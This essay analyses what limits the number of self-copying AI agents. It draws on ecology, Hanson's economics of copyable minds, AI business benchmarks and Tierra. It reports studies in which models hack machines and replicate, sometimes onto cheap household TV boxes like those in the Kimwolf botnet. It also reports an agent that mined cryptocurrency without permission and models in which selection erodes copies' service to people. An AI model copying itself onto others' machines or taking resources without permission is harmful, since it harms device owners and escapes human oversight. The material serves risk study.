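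Even with 8,000 machines and plenty of everything else, K would be below 8,000 if copies kept shutting down. The nest-box model, with M machines in place of the boxes, shows how far below. If each copy would start b new copies a day with every machine free, and copies shut down at a rate of m per day, births balance deaths when

K = M(1 − m/b)

With b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, K is 6,400. If m is higher than b, the population dies out, however many machines there are.

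In 2025, AI models' limited ability to set up and maintain copies of themselves was probably a bigger obstacle than a shortage of hardware. In the AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, seven leading models did well at obtaining compute but struggled to install themselves on it, which lowers the birth rate (b), and to keep their access to it, which raises the death rate (m).

### Which hardware can run a copy

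In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a model with 27 billion parameters ran on a single A100, a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 122 billion parameters needed two H100s, which are newer and have the same amount of memory each. Few households own such processors, so most of the machines that could run these copies are in data centers and businesses.

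In Anthropic's October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman used much cheaper hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which could run the model together although no single box could hold it. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

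The 15 boxes together produced only 0.39 tokens per second, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, the boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, and a job that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands would take an agent about three days.

The size of a large botnet, a network of devices controlled by malicious software, gives a rough idea of how many such boxes are exposed. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet infected more than 2 million devices worldwide. Two-thirds of them, or about 1.3 million, were Android TV boxes with no built-in security. In groups of 15, these boxes could hold 89,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, and all the copies together would produce about 35,000 tokens per second.

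The true number would probably be lower, because some boxes may have less memory than the ones Zhou and Freeman used, and boxes in different homes would probably exchange data more slowly than boxes in a laboratory. Kimwolf doesn't spread an AI model, so it shows only that many devices are vulnerable.

A model also has to be small enough to run on the available hardware and capable enough to copy itself. Zhou and Freeman tested this in a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to complete the whole copying cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

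In these tests, the only model that could complete the cycle was too big for the devices. K for a self-sufficient AI population on such devices would therefore have been zero, even though there are millions of them. Zhou and Freeman expect that to change if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They roughly estimate that one would then match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

The carrying capacity, K, could rise without any new hardware if copies got better at setting up new ones. Nolan reports that small models had a 45% success rate at setting up a model on a device, and that success in later generations rose to as much as 84% when models left notes for later copies. If each copy makes one attempt every four days, copies shut down at a rate of 0.1 per day, and there are 8,000 machines, a 45% success rate gives a copying rate, b, of about 0.11 per day and a K of about 900. At 84%,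 b is 0.21 and K is about 4,200. Because the notes pass from copy to copy, selection could act on them.

Critics dispute how much the study shows about self-replication. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had launched the AI programs with their own software, told them to spread, and left the target machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, while the business professor Ethan Mollick saw the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

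These objections mostly concern the birth rate. Because the targets were open, the tests can't show how often copying would succeed against real devices, and Zhou and Freeman describe their result as an upper bound. The objections don't affect the finding most relevant to hardware, that 15 cheap boxes can run a fairly capable model. Neither Zhou and Freeman nor their critics estimated how many copies the world's household devices could support.

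### How fast copies would reach the limit

Zhou and Freeman's doubling time of days is slow for software. If the population doubled every three days, a single copy would have about 83,000 descendants after 49 days. If ten times as many machines were available, filling them would take only ten days longer. An error in estimating the carrying capacity, K, therefore changes the final number of copies much more than it changes the time available to respond.

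Copies on data-center hardware could multiply much faster. In one of Palisade's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself through three machines in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then stopped it, so the test gave little evidence of how long copies would last.

Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from the copying times and success rates it measured. In one simulated scenario, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. At a constant growth rate, the number would have doubled about every 53 minutes.

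The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, so its model has a growth rate (r) but no carrying capacity (K). At the same pace, the 13,000 replicas present after twelve hours would become 169 million by the end of the first day. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus installed copies of the 122-billion-parameter model, each of which ran on two H100s. The replicas would need 26,000 H100s after twelve hours and 338 million after a day, far more than exist.

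If the agents could instead reach enough suitable hardware for 1,000 replicas, K would be 1,000. With the same r, the logistic equation then gives 102 replicas after six hours, close to the 114 in the unlimited projection, but only about 930 after twelve hours.

Palisade's researchers call the projection an upper limit. They gave their test machines weak defenses and told the agents which ones to attack, whereas a rogue agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors by itself. The simulator is therefore useful for thinking about the first few hours of an outbreak in favorable conditions, but it can't show where growth would stop.

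### Why copying might push income down to cost

The economist Robin Hanson has the most developed theory of what limits the number of agents that earn enough to cover their own costs. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he considered what would happen if people learned to run a human mind on a computer before they could build an AI of human ability. He called such minds uploads, and later "ems", short for emulations. Because they would be cheap and quick to copy, he expected them to multiply fast and wages to fall, although total wealth should rise.

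The argument resembles the one Thomas Malthus made in 1798, that when a population can grow faster than output, wages fall toward subsistence. In the example above, suppose hardware is plentiful and there is $1 million of work a day. If 1,000 copies share it, each earns $1,000 a day and costs $50, so adding a copy is very profitable. But new copies compete for the same work, so each earns $100 when there are 10,000 copies and $50 when there are 20,000. Another copy would then lose money, so copying stops. If the population doubled every three days, it would grow from 1,000 copies to 20,000 in 13 days.

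Hanson gave a fuller formula for the final wage in an interview with Gizmodo. The wage for each type of job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The share of training can matter for rare skills. Suppose it costs $1 million to train an agent for a job, and the copies must earn this back over 100 days. Training then adds 50 cents a day to the wage each copy needs if the job requires 20,000 copies, but $100 a day, twice the cost of the hardware, if it requires only 100.

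This final wage is like R*, with income as the resource. If one lineage breaks even at $50 a day and another can do the same work for $40, the second can keep growing after the wage falls below $50, but the first can't. Human workers would be in the same position as the first lineage if they needed more than $50 a day to live. In a passage quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that most people in such an economy might be "idle rentiers" who live poorly on income from their savings.

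One objection is that Malthus was wrong about people. Bostrom (2009) explains that the economy grew faster than Malthus expected and the population grew more slowly. When Bostrom wrote, the world's population was growing by just over 1% a year, while its economy had grown by about 3% a year for three decades. Birth rates had also fallen sharply in rich countries, which Malthus would not have expected.

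In an Econlib discussion of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans, but thinks it would apply once people could copy minds like software. This seems right as far as speed is concerned. No economy has ever doubled in three days, so a population of copies that could double that fast would soon catch up with any growth in the available work.

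Besides speed, the argument assumes that many competing owners, or the copies themselves, can make more copies whenever it pays. If one company owned the only suitable model, it could earn the same $1 million a day from 10,000 copies as from 20,000 and save $500,000 a day in running costs, so it would have no reason to let the wage fall to $50. Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could also keep pay above the cost of hardware. At a minimum of $100 a day, the $1 million would pay for 10,000 copies.

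Another assumption is that enough of the copies, or their owners, would accept work that only just pays. Hanson argues that selection would favor uploads that reproduce even when life is hard or short, so most uploads would eventually value such a life. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objected that if only a tiny, hand-picked group of people were copied, they would probably be humble workaholics with little personal life. Most of Hanson's detailed predictions would then be wrong, he argued, because they are based on how ordinary humans behave. But such workers would be even more willing to accept low pay, so this objection does little to weaken the prediction about wages.

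The assumption of a fixed amount of work is weaker. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines at first mostly complement human workers, so wages rise as computers get more productive. Later, machines do most jobs, and wages can fall. Copies could complement each other in a similar way. If some copies design products and others test them, more designers mean more work for testers. If copying remained easy, the wage would still tend to fall to cost, but at a larger population than the original amount of work would suggest.

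### Human help that has to go around

Independently of wages, a shortage of human help after failures can limit the number of copies. Copies that share the same weights or infrastructure can all fail together, and they may then need people to restore them. In one part of their model, Lo and Zhao assume that people can provide only a fixed amount of this help, H, after each failure. With N copies, counted in units of compute, the help per copy is H/N. This amount shrinks as the population grows, so the limit is a form of density dependence.

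A simplified version with figures from one of their simulations shows how a limit arises. In it, a lineage grows by 50% in each normal cycle of training and deployment, and a shared failure happens every twentieth cycle. The population grows about 2,200-fold over the 19 normal cycles. After a failure, the lineage can restore only 3 in every 10,000 copies by itself, and people can restore 10 more copies.

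In this version, the population rises to about 66,000 before each failure. The failure leaves 30 copies, 20 restored by the lineage and 10 by people, and these grow back to about 66,000. If the population reached 200,000, the next failure would leave 70 copies, which would grow to only about 155,000. Without human help, each peak would be a third lower than the last, and the lineage would die out. If people could restore 20 copies instead of 10, the peaks would double.

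The result is very different if the lineage can restore half its copies by itself. The population is then over a thousand times larger at each peak than at the one before, with or without help from people. Lo and Zhao prove a general condition for this. If p is the chance of a failure in any cycle, h the average number of copies that each one leaves after a failure without human help, and m the number it leaves in a normal cycle, the population can grow without bound when

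p ln h + (1 − p) ln m > 0

With p at 0.05 and m at 1.5, the left side is 0.35 when h is 0.5 and −0.02 when h is 0.0003. The population can grow without bound only in the model, where m stays the same however large the population gets. In the real world, a shortage of hardware or work would lower m, so the other limits would remain even if the agents stopped depending on people.

As the population grows, each copy gets less help from people, which also changes the behavior that selection favors. In the model, copies can spend some of their resources on serving people, who then favor those copies when deciding which ones to restore. That preference benefits a copy less when there is little help per copy. Suppose serving people uses 10% of a copy's resources and people target their help with 98% accuracy. For the lineage that can restore 3 in 10,000 of its copies, with H at 10, Lo and Zhao's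 formula implies that selection stops favoring any service to people at about 16,000 copies.

In Lo and Zhao's simulation of a similar lineage, service to people disappeared during long periods without a failure and returned when failures reduced the population. When copies could restore half their number by themselves, service eventually disappeared for good. Crowding can therefore change how AI agents treat people even if it doesn't stop the population from growing. This assumes, as Lo and Zhao do, that the total help people provide stays fixed, but people might well provide more if they came to rely on more copies.

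### When the limits move

K for AI agents could change faster and for more reasons than the carrying capacity of a pasture, which changes from year to year with the rain. The table shows how changing one factor at a time affects the original example, assuming the rent for each machine stays the same.

| Change | Hardware allows | Cash allows | Paid work allows | Human help allows | Smallest limit |
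|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Twice as many machines | 16,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Each copy needs half the compute | 16,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Paid work doubles | 8,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Paid work falls by three-quarters | 8,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

Making the agent cheaper to run has the largest effect because it relaxes three limits at once. Two copies can share each machine, and each needs half as much income and cash. Human help then becomes the scarcest resource. A lineage that had been competing for machines would now compete for people's time, so selection might favor different traits, such as the ability to work unsupervised. Each copy's earnings would also depend on its abilities, and smaller models might earn less.

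The cash limit is probably the least stable of the four, because as long as copies earn more than they cost, their savings grow and can support more copies. It would matter most to a new lineage or one whose income barely covered its costs.

Agents might also create income for each other. Suppose each copy brings in $10 a day of new work that any copy could do, perhaps by starting businesses that hire other agents. The total work is now $1 million a day plus $10 for each copy, which supports 25,000 copies instead of 20,000. If each copy brought in $40 of new work, the total would support 100,000. At $50, each copy would create enough work to pay for itself, and the amount of paid work would no longer limit the number of copies.

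An agent can turn computing power into money without customers by mining cryptocurrency. A December 2025 study by scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that did this without permission (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). An agent that rents its machines gains from mining only if the coins are worth more than the rent, but one that uses someone else's machine for free can keep whatever it earns. Mining also takes up computing power, so it would ease a shortage of money but worsen any shortage of hardware.

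If K keeps moving, the population may never settle at it. Whether it stays close depends on how fast K grows compared with how fast the copies can. Suppose K grows steadily at a rate g, and the population follows the logistic equation with growth rate r. If r is higher than g, the population settles at a constant fraction of K:

N/K = 1 − g/r

If the copies can double every three days and K grows by 10% a month, N stays at about 98.6% of K. The copies are crowded almost all the time even though their number also grows by 10% a month, so steady growth alone doesn't show that a population is free of limits. But if the copies could grow by at most 10% a month and K grew by 8%, N would be only about 19% of K. If K grew faster than the copies could, N would become an ever smaller fraction of K.

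Rogue agents that copied themselves in hours or days would probably be near carrying capacity unless something else, such as a security team, held their numbers down. Models that spread only when companies build and deploy them could stay far from any limit for years if hardware and demand grew quickly enough. The same computing boom could therefore produce K-selection among the rogue agents and r-selection among the deployed models.

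No limit on the number of AI copies can rise exponentially forever, but some can rise for much longer than others. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers an economy in which AI can do human work. In the short run, adding AI may be easier than building factories and equipment, so physical capital would become scarce. Technological progress might compensate for a while by making labor more productive. In the long run, Epoch AI expects that progress to slow and the main constraints to be resources such as land and energy, which investment can't expand.

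## Capability against number on a fixed budget

A lineage with a limited supply of compute or money can run many small copies or a few large ones. Which option earns more depends on how much of that supply each copy uses and how quickly a copy's earnings rise with its size.

### What a copy costs

Copying the file costs almost nothing. If an agent rents its model, the file is about a megabyte of text. Copying even a terabyte of weights takes only storage space and upload time.

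Starting a copy adds to the cost. The agent has to find a machine or open an account, install the software and load the model, which took about 54 minutes per copy in Palisade's test. A copy that is going to run a business also needs some starting capital. These costs occur only once per copy, so they matter most when copies don't last long. Suppose a copy costs $2 to start and $10 a day to run. Starting it accounts for 0.2% of the total cost if it lasts 100 days and 83% if it lasts an hour.

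A copy incurs costs for as long as it runs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists the costs of an agent that funds itself: model use, other tools, servers, transaction fees and wasted attempts. The agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers the total.

AI agents face a trade-off between number and capability because running a copy isn't free. If it were, a lineage could have as many copies of the best model as it liked. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, writes that software agents can be "spawned and retired at near-zero marginal cost", which may be true of copying and starting them but not of running them. Vallier accordingly gives each lineage a budget and assumes that selection favors those with the highest return on compute.

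### A model of size and earnings

Suppose a lineage has C units of compute and divides them equally among copies of size c, so that it runs C/c copies. Suppose also that each copy earns c^β, where β (beta) measures how quickly earnings rise with size. Doubling a copy's size then multiplies its earnings by 2^β. Total income is

(C/c) × c^β = C·c^(β−1)

If β is above 1, total income rises with c, so a few large copies earn the most. If β is below 1, total income falls as c rises, so many small copies earn the most. If β is exactly 1, total income is the same whatever the size of the copies. The table gives the total income from 100 units of compute.

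| Copies | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of size 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 copies of size 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 copy of size 100 | 25 | 100 | 398 |

For β below 1, the model implies that making copies smaller always increases total income. In practice, some overhead doesn't shrink with the copy. Each copy may need its own account, server software and share of someone's attention. If this overhead uses h units of compute per copy, the lineage can run only C/(c + h) copies, and total income becomes C·c^β/(c + h).

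Making every copy 1% larger raises each one's earnings by about β%, but it lowers the number of copies by about c/(c + h)%. Income is highest where the two effects balance, at β = c/(c + h), which gives

c = βh/(1 − β)

With β = 0.7 and h = 3, the best size is 7. The next table again assumes 100 units of compute.

| Size of each copy, c | Number of copies | Income per copy | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
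| 1 | 25 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 3.9 | 39.0 |
| 17 | 5 | 7.3 | 36.3 |
| 47 | 2 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| 97 | 1 | 24.6 | 24.6 |

The best size doesn't depend on C, so a lineage that doubled its compute should run twenty copies of size 7 rather than ten larger ones. But it depends heavily on β. With the same overhead, the best size is 3 when β is 0.5 and 27 when β is 0.9. If β is 1 or more, overhead strengthens the case for a single large copy.

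β can be estimated by comparing two agents. If one costs ten times as much to run as another and earns five times as much, β is ln 5/ln 10, or about 0.7.

### Agents that run businesses

The most direct evidence on earnings comes from several recent tests in which AI agents run simulated businesses. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five language models 40,000 yuan and a network of 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days. Over three runs, GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,350 yuan and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 133,920. GPT's fees were about 80 times DeepSeek's, but its assets grew only about 2.9 times as much, which gives a β of about 0.24. If fees were all that mattered, 80 DeepSeek agents, each with its own network, would earn about 28 times as much as one GPT agent.

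But those 80 agents would also need 1,600 vending machines and 3.2 million yuan. Model fees for the whole period are about $3 for DeepSeek and about $240 for GPT. If each network also had an overhead, h, of more than about $125 from the same budget, GPT would earn more per dollar. Cheap agents are therefore the better buy when model fees are the main cost, but not when each business ties up something else that is scarce.

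*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had each of eight models run a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days, while other AI agents ran the farms, the shops and a rival roaster. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Model fees | Net income before fees | Net income per dollar of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2.10 | $2,471 | $1,177 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $41.90 | $15,925 | $380 |
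| GPT-6 Astra | $116.10 | $14,369 | $124 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $155.90 | $5,577 | $36 |

Comparing Sonnet with DeepSeek gives a β of 0.62, and Opus with DeepSeek gives 0.19. Opus cost nearly four times as much as Sonnet and earned about a third as much, so β is negative between those two. As in AutoVend, DeepSeek earned the most per dollar of fees. But every roaster started with $7,000 in cash, far more than any model's fees, and Sonnet earned over six times as much as DeepSeek from the same cash.

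These estimates of β are rough. They compare fees instead of the compute each copy needs, and fees depend on a company's prices and on how much text the model produces. The ranking of models also varies with the business. Sonnet came first of eight in CoffeeBench but fourth of five in AutoVend. For some work the best cheap agent may not be a language model, since a simple rule-following program beat four of the five models in AutoVend and three of the eight in CoffeeBench.

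The model's total also assumes that each copy has its own customers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which usually four AI-run vending businesses shared one pool of customers. If sharing customers halved what each of four such businesses earned, together they would earn twice as much as one business on its own, rather than four times.

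A second exponent, s, can represent this overlap. If n copies of size c together earn n^s × c^β, and n is C/c, then total income is C^s × c^(β−s). Many small copies earn more than a few large ones only if s is greater than β. When every copy has its own customers, s is 1, as in the original model. In the example of the four businesses, s is 0.5. That would favor small copies if β were 0.24, as in AutoVend, but not if it were 0.62, as in the comparison of Sonnet with DeepSeek.

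Starting capital also affects earnings. *CEO-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Fable 5's results in two simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, where an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*), the model turned $500 into about $5,700 on average. In its best run of CEO-Bench, it turned $1 million into $12.6 million. The final balance was 11 to 13 times the starting capital in both cases, but the dollar gain was more than 2,000 times larger in CEO-Bench. If returns are proportional to capital, dividing the same capital among more copies of a model doesn't change the expected total. But it leaves each copy with a smaller reserve against losses, and in the CEO-Bench run the balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before it recovered.

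### When no number of weak copies is enough

If an agent loses money on average, running more copies of it increases the loss. In Fan, Shen and colleagues' *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each started with ¥100,000 and ran up to four online stores for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of about ¥1.4 million. Three models finished with less than they started with. The weakest, Qwen3.5-Plus, went bankrupt in four of its five runs and finished with an average of ¥1,100. At that average, ten copies of Qwen3.5-Plus, each starting with ¥100,000, would have lost nearly ¥1 million in total.

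The formula c^β can't describe a loss because it is always positive. A simple correction is to charge each copy a fixed fee. If each copy earns c^0.7 but pays a fee of 2, then 100 copies of size 1 lose 100 in total, ten copies of size 10 make 30, and one copy of size 100 makes 23. Just above the break-even size, a small increase in size raises profit by a much larger percentage, as if β were far above 1. At larger sizes, profit grows more slowly than size, so the best copies are neither the smallest nor the largest.

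Long tasks can create a threshold even without fees. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A strong agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of its attempts, so it needs about three attempts on average. A weak agent that gets each step right 70% of the time needs about 1,250. The strong agent would be cheaper even if the weak one cost a hundredth as much per attempt.

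If each step is checked and the agent repeats only the steps that fail, the weak agent needs about 29 steps to finish the job and the strong one about 21. The weak agent then finishes more jobs on the same budget if its steps are even a third cheaper. Extra weak copies therefore keep adding output on jobs that divide into small pieces with reliable checks, such as writing a function that has to pass a test, but they add little when an undetected early mistake can ruin a long piece of work.

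### Many attempts by a small model

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how far repeated attempts can replace capability on command-line tasks. It compared two 9-billion-parameter models with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and gave each model 32 fresh attempts at every task. The table shows the results for GLM-5.2 and the better small model, Tmax-9B.

| | Easier set, 100 tasks | Harder set, 89 tasks |
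|---|---|---|
| Tmax-9B, one attempt | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| Tmax-9B, at least one success in 32 attempts | 84.0% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

On the harder tasks, 32 attempts by the small model were about as good as one by the large model, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so if all attempts are equally long, the 32 small ones need about seven times as much arithmetic as the single large one. But about 80 copies of the small model's weights would fit in the memory that GLM-5.2's weights take up. A lineage short of processor time should therefore use GLM-5.2 for these tasks, while one short of memory might do better with the small model.

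This comparison also assumes that something can identify the successful attempt. The benchmark's tests did so here, but an agent doing paid work may have to judge for itself. Suvarna and colleagues had each model choose the most promising of 32 finished attempts. By their figures, Tmax-9B would succeed on about 62% of the easier tasks and 45% of the harder ones if it chose among its own attempts, which is lower than GLM-5.2's success rate with a single attempt.

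If GLM-5.2 chose among Tmax-9B's attempts, success would rise to about 76% on the easier tasks, slightly better than GLM-5.2 alone in one attempt, but would reach only about 47% on the harder tasks. A mixture of sizes can therefore beat either size alone, though the large model has to read 32 logs to make each choice. Vallier's theory predicts such mixtures of a few capable planners and many cheap workers when budget and capacity are both limited.

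On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. This doesn't prove that Qwen3.5-9B can't do the task, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 32 attempts about one time in five. But Qwen3.5-9B had estimated its chance of success at 88%. A lineage of small copies that overestimated its abilities this much could waste much of its compute on tasks it can't do.

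Repetition works best when attempts are independent. In *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026), the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 79.0% to 92.5% with five times the token budget. With ten times the original budget, it fell to 82.0%, because records of failed attempts built up and interfered with later ones. A single attempt by the larger GPT-4o scored 86.5%. These are older models, but *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result. For models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no self-review method did better than asking the model again with the same number of tokens. Several fresh copies may therefore do better than one copy that keeps correcting itself.

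Even fresh attempts start to repeat each other. When GPT-5.4-mini proposed new crystal compositions in *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026), repeated proposals outnumbered useful new ones after about 3,300 to 4,500 samples. The small model could be good enough for finding 25 candidates, but much less so for searching a large space.

### Copies that share one job

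Copies can also work together, but they then use part of their budget to communicate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams had the same total computing budget as single agents, so each member could do less work than an agent on its own. On financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents. On planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower. The average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

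The planning tasks were often short sequences in which each step depended on the last. A single agent could craft an object in three steps, while a team had one member look up the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see. Across all tasks, teams had an overhead of 58 to 515%, depending on their structure. Using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The equation behind that figure explains well under half of the variation in results, so 45% is only a rough guide.

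Other work also finds that splitting a job among agents is often a poor use of a fixed budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require linking several facts, when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. Their theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything in its context, the text it can consider at once.

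*WybeCoder* (2026) measured how much computation an agent or team can use before starting another copy becomes more useful. On a test that required writing code and proving it correct, a single agent working step by step benefited from more computation up to about 22 model calls, after which a second independent attempt was a better use of the calls. For a team that divided the proof into smaller goals, the switch came at about 1,200 calls. Good organization can therefore greatly increase how much computation one group can use before it is better to start another.

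Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) explain some of these limits in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. In their theory, β measures how quickly one agent's accuracy on a task, rather than its income, improves with compute. An exponent s measures how quickly a team's accuracy improves with the number of agents, after allowing for shared errors and information lost in messages. Before accuracy levels off, a team beats a single agent on the same budget exactly when s is greater than β. This condition has the same form as the one for businesses that share customers.

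Shared errors are a particular problem for copies of one agent. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and the copies vote. If their errors are independent, a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if all the copies give the same answer on half the questions, still with a 60% chance of being right, and err independently on the rest, the group is right only about 79% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 80%. A lineage whose copies take separate jobs doesn't have to combine their answers, though its copies could still all fail at the same kinds of work.

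### Shared servers and scattered devices

So far, each copy has paid for all the compute it uses. But a large model is much cheaper per conversation when a provider serves many conversations from one set of weights. GLM-5.2's weights take about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Suppose each conversation needs another 10 gigabytes for its history, and that a 9-billion-parameter model needs 9 gigabytes for its weights and 2 for each conversation.

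| Conversations sharing one set of weights | Memory per conversation, large model | Memory per conversation, small model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 754 GB | 11 GB | 69 |
| 50 | 25 GB | 2.2 GB | 11 |

If the large model earned 20 times as much per conversation as the small one, the small model would still earn more per gigabyte when every copy had its own weights. The large model would earn more per gigabyte when 50 copies shared one set of weights. Agents that rent their models can benefit from sharing through lower prices. Agents that have their own weights benefit only if many of them run in the same place.

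*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) explains that a device serving one user often has processing power to spare, so generating several attempts in parallel from one model takes little longer than generating one. If memory is the limit, a smaller model that makes several attempts can be better than the largest model that fits.

Scattered devices have the opposite problem, because each can hold only a model of limited size. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) describes devices without cloud access as running models of about 1 to 4 gigabytes. Even if β were well above 1, a lineage spread across a thousand such devices couldn't simply pool them to run one large copy. It could split a model across several devices, as Zhou and Freeman did with TV boxes, but passing data between them would slow them down.

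If β is 1.3, ten devices working as one must keep at least 59% of their combined capacity to earn more than ten separate copies would. If β is below 1, the separate copies earn more even if combining the devices loses no speed. The exception is work that requires a model too large for one device, because even a slow copy spread across all ten could earn something where ten separate copies would earn nothing.

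## What self-copying programs have done under limits

When a lineage divides a fixed supply of compute among its copies, whether small or large copies earn more depends on β, the exponent for how quickly earnings rise with size. In Tierra, a virtual computer, an experimenter could set a similar exponent directly and watch what evolved.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), by the ecologist Thomas Ray, describes Tierra, a system in which short programs copy themselves in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one handwritten program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Its first copy took 839 processor steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs and their unfinished offspring had filled 80% of the memory. From then on, the system deleted programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest, though programs that made errors were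 deleted sooner. Random copying errors made the programs vary.

### How Tierra shared out processor time

The programs take turns on the processor. The number of steps in a turn is proportional to the program's length, L, raised to a power, p, that Ray could choose. Copying a program takes a number of steps roughly proportional to L, so its copying speed is proportional to

L^p / L = L^(p−1)

This has the same form as the total income formula, C·c^(β−1), with p in place of β. If p is 0, every program gets equal turns, so a program half as long copies itself twice as fast. The table gives copying speeds relative to an 80-instruction program, along with Ray's results from *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a fuller account of the same work.

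| Power, p | Speed at 40 instructions | Speed at 160 instructions | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (here 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | Programs shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Lengths stayed in the eighties for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 |
| Above 1 (here 1.5) | 0.7 | 1.4 | Programs usually grew to the upper hundreds, and in one run beyond 23,000 |

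The shortest program had 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps to copy itself. The same memory that held 375 of the original programs could hold about 1,360 of these, so carrying capacity, K, measured in copies, more than tripled.

Under any sharing rule, longer programs were more likely to be copied with errors. At Ray's usual rate of one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, a copy of an 80-instruction program has a 3 to 8% chance of containing an error, and a copy of a 1,000-instruction program has a 33 to 63% chance. Two populations died out shortly after their programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and Ray thought the programs had probably become too long to copy reliably. AI models avoid this problem because computers can copy their files exactly.

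Shorter programs weren't always more efficient. In *Complex Structures* (1995), Ray compared eight runs with a different instruction set and an 82-instruction ancestor, all under a rule that favored small programs. The ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and went back to copy the next. Some of its descendants copied two or three instructions before each check, which made them longer but saved steps. The last two columns of the table show how fast each program would copy itself, compared with the ancestor, under two different rules.

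| Length | Steps per instruction copied | Steps per copy | Speed with equal turns | Speed with turns proportional to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 8.39 | 688 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 43 | 3.33 | 143 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 35 | 3.49 | 122 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 3.96 | 95 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 23 | 4.96 | 114 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

The 24-instruction program is the fastest when every program gets equal turns. Changing only the sharing rule, so that turns are proportional to length, makes the 43-instruction program the fastest.

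### Parasites

Shrinking also produced programs that couldn't copy themselves alone. A change to one bit of the original program could make it locate its own end incorrectly, so its offspring had only the first 45 instructions and lacked the copying code. Like Spiegelman's shortened RNA, such a program can multiply only if something else provides what it has lost. In Tierra, programs couldn't overwrite each other but could run each other's code, so the short program used a neighbor's copying instructions.

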